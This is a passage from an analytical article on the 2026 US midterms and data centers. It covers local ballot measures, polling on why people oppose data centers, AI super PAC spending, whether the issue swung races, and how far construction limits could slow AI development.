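| Cumberland County, New Jersey | Whether there was support for data centers in one township | 87% against | Talking Points Memo |

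Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Truthout counts 11 outright bans there and seven other restrictions. The most common restriction, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in Kansas approved a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. No state voted to ban data centers. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on those above 25 megawatts, but it did not qualify for the ballot.

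The industry's one victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters refused to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. A data center was already in progress there, and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue. Opponents of nuclear power had similar difficulty closing plants that were already running.

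About 266,000 people voted on the local measures, and 77% of them wanted restrictions, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), an article from More Perfect Union, a media group that campaigns for workers. For every one of these voters, more than 400 people vote in a typical midterm. They also lived in places where somebody had cared enough to propose a measure. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults in Ohio opposed a data center in their community, well below the share who voted for the bans in Urbana and Hubbard. But part of that gap may exist only because polls, unlike ballots, usually let people say they are undecided.

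Citizens, rather than officials, proposed more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Some similar proposals never reached voters. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Cases like this fit the idea that institutions block what the public wants, but local governments had also acted without being forced to. Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, while Congress had passed nothing comparable.

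### Why people oppose data centers

National polls found that majorities opposed data centers throughout the second half of 2026. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, while support fell from 21% to 14%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026). People under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%. A December 2025 poll cited by Truthout found that Americans would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near a data center.

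The New York Times and Siena poll recorded people's reasons, as did an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The researchers describe the August survey in The Conversation (2026).

| Reason or main concern | August survey | New York Times and Siena, September |
|---|---|---|
| Water or the environment | 28% | 32% |
| Quality of life, or effects on local communities and resources | 15% | 21% |
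| Distrust or dislike of AI or its industry | 13% | 18% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% | – |
| Regulation of AI | – | 10% |
| Local economy and jobs | – | 9% |

Few people mentioned electricity bills, considering how much candidates talked about them. Some may have counted electricity prices as a strain on local resources. In the August survey, one person who complained about quality of life listed noise, energy and the look of the buildings together.

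Between 13% and 18% gave distrust of AI as a reason. People answer with what first comes to mind, and when asked about a building, they naturally talk about the building. Someone who objects to the noise could also fear what the computers inside are doing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for both rising energy prices and voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods.

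Exit poll results from CBS News give some support to Steinhauser's view. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But dislike of AI probably did not cause the rise in opposition that Annenberg found, because the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise over the same months. Something else must have changed, such as the number of projects near people's homes or the amount of news about them.

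Many Americans seem to think the country is building too many data centers, not just that they are being built too close to home. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 61% opposed building data centers for AI anywhere in the United States, while 34% were in favour. In an ABC News poll in October, about two-thirds opposed new data centers in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. By contrast, most Americans in 1978 wanted more nuclear plants somewhere, but not nearby. The opposition to data centers may, however, be due to the water and electricity they use.

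Democrats and Republicans differ less on data centers than on most issues, but there is still a gap. In the September poll, 75% of Democrats opposed building AI data centers, while people who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 49% in favour and 47% opposed. When asked about a local data center, majorities in both parties usually oppose it. Republicans may accept Trump's case that the country needs data centers but not want one in their own county.

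The industry usually answers that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that communities were already feeling the benefits, according to Boston 25 News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*. In earlier CBS News polling, more people expected a data center to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it.

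### Super PACs for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours regulation, launched in June to oppose Leading the Future, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

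The table combines figures from Stan and from Miller and colleagues.

| Race | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| Democratic primary, Valerie Foushee's House seat | Public First, over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz in the primaries | Moskowitz won the seat |
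| Senate, South Carolina | Super PACs linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but his defeat is weak evidence that the industry can punish its critics. His supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between a candidate who wanted AI regulated and one who didn't. The attack may still deter legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills, because they have seen that they could be targeted too. Any bills that were never introduced for that reason would not show up in election results.

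Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing candidates who are going to win anyway may give a donor access to them later, but it doesn't show whether the money wins votes.

South Carolina was a harder contest, because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 and Graham was the sitting senator. Her opponent, the Democrat Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and also campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection for children online. The industry's $4.8 million was not enough to save Graham's seat, but it arrived in the last weeks, when she already seemed to be in trouble, so her defeat does not show that the industry's support hurt her.

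The industry's critics were also well funded. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, more than the AI super PACs on both sides spent combined. Technology donors gave far more if their other political spending is included. Elon Musk spent about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, and a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $55 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. But these donors had other aims, so not all of this money should be counted as spending for AI.

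In the local votes, technology companies and their allies outspent citizens by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group quoted in Capital B. The group is a party to the dispute, but the results would be remarkable even if the spending gap were much smaller. In California's 1976 vote on nuclear power, the side with far more money won easily. Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

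### Did data centers decide any races?

Democrats who attacked data centers won governor's races in several states. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and became the first Democrat elected governor in more than 30 years. Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had wanted Texas to be the center of AI development, but announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

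Republican officials took the threat seriously. A memo from the party's Senate campaign committee, quoted by Truthout, called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Jon Husted, the Ohio senator Brown was trying to unseat. Brown's advertisements called Husted the face of data centers in the state.

Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so for data centers to have decided the race, about 2.5% of voters would have had to switch to Brown over the issue. Nationally, 3% of voters told NBC that data centers were the country's most important issue, and many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. The share may have been higher in Ohio, and an issue can also move people who rank it second or third. The available figures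 therefore do not establish whether data centers decided the race.

Democrats had many other advantages. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and AP (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters meant their vote for Congress to express opposition to him. The swing reached places with very different local issues. According to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), polls had understated the Democrats' margin by at least 2 points in 21 of 27 races for governor or senator. If late anger about data centers had caused these errors, the error in Ohio's Senate race would probably have been large, but it was only 2 points, compared with 8.5 in North Carolina's. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because polls in Ohio may already have reflected the anger.

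Lists of winners and losers can mislead in an election like this. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published as "boosters" on AI policy. It does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so the figure does not show whether boosters were more likely to lose. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium on data centers, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but do not say how many candidates with the same position lost.

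In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic remained after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. But people who had turned against Trump for other reasons might also have turned against the data centers he was promoting. Ruling this out would have required surveying the same people before and after the issue became prominent.

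Two other findings suggest that few voters switched parties. In the exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason also mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. Another likely reason is that campaigns bought more of these advertisements in difficult races, where Democrats would have done worse anyway.

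### Is a vote against data centers a vote to slow AI?

Krueger thinks voters were really asking for a pause on AI. The best evidence for his view is that people who dislike AI are more opposed to data centers, that most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and that a majority opposes building AI data centers anywhere in the country. Data centers may be the only part of the industry that ordinary people get to vote on.

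But the measures suggest a narrower aim. Several set limits on size or duration, and others gave residents a say over individual projects. The Washington Post argued that voters were "demanding better terms", according to The Week's *Data centers*. UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes* reports that Amy Acton, the next governor of Ohio, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would require companies to pay all the utility costs and use only union labour. A company could meet both conditions and still use the data center to train a more powerful model.

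Without slowing AI, companies could address most of the reasons people give. They could cool computers with less water, build further from houses and pay for their own power stations. If opposition then fell sharply, the Washington Post would be right, but if it stayed high, Krueger's view would look stronger. Only the 13% to 18% who mentioned distrust of AI gave a reason that these changes would not remove. In the September poll, that would be at most about 18% of likely voters, or about 11% if the figure applies only to the 61% who were opposed.

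Campaigners spent three years trying to get people to act on the danger of superintelligence, and their largest marches drew hundreds of people. By contrast, opponents of data centers put dozens of measures on the ballot within about a year and won nearly all of them. This is consistent with people acting more readily on harms they can see than on a risk they can't verify.

Another difference was that a town can ban data centers, but voters had no ballot measure on superintelligence. Opponents of data centers also asked people to give up very little, because a resident of Urbana can use the same chatbots wherever the computers are. Some of the measures would probably have failed if they had cut off residents' access to AI.

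### How much limits on construction would slow AI

A national halt to data center construction would eventually slow AI development, but local bans have had little effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, and that companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The article gives no source for these figures. If they are right, the delayed projects equal about 6% of the planned capacity.

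A shortage of that size would delay companies very little. If the computing power available for AI grew fourfold each year, having 6% less of it would put them about two weeks behind, and having half as much would put them six months behind. A lasting reduction in growth would matter more. If limits on construction cut growth from fourfold to twofold a year, an increase that would have taken two years would take four. The delay to AI itself would be shorter than these figures, because companies could reserve scarce computers for training and find more efficient methods.

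According to National Law Review, the caps on electrical demand, at 20 to 25 megawatts, allow what people think of as a normal data center but exclude the huge campuses that AI companies want. A one-gigawatt site would need 40 times the power that a 25-megawatt cap allows. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Companies can split a training run between many small sites, but this is more difficult than using one large site.

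Local limits mostly affect future projects, because state laws often protect projects that already have approval. A developer refused by one town can also try the next. In August OpenAI said it had secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a planned campus in southern Ohio, where the bans in Urbana and Hubbard do not apply and construction is due to begin this year. Limits may even help companies that already own data centers. National Law Review predicts that existing capacity will become more valuable as new capacity becomes harder to build.

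Statewide moratoriums could do much more than local measures, especially in Texas, which has more than 400 data centers, but they can be hard to enforce. After Abbott said Texas would stop issuing permits, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still granting some, and officials had to shut down an automatic permitting system. Hinojosa has promised a real moratorium, but she does not take office until January. More local votes were due in Arkansas on 1 December and in North Dakota on 15 December.

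Shares in AI companies plunged immediately after the election, The Week reports. Lawyers for the industry recommended adapting to the new rules, and National Law Review advised developers to secure their existing approvals, reach out to communities early and offer them clear benefits. That advice treats the opposition as a dispute over the terms on which data centers are built. Companies could also build abroad, but days after the midterms Trump threatened to penalise American companies that did so. If he carried out that threat while more states stopped construction, companies would have fewer places to build. Carrying it out would therefore help to slow AI development, which Trump has refused to do.
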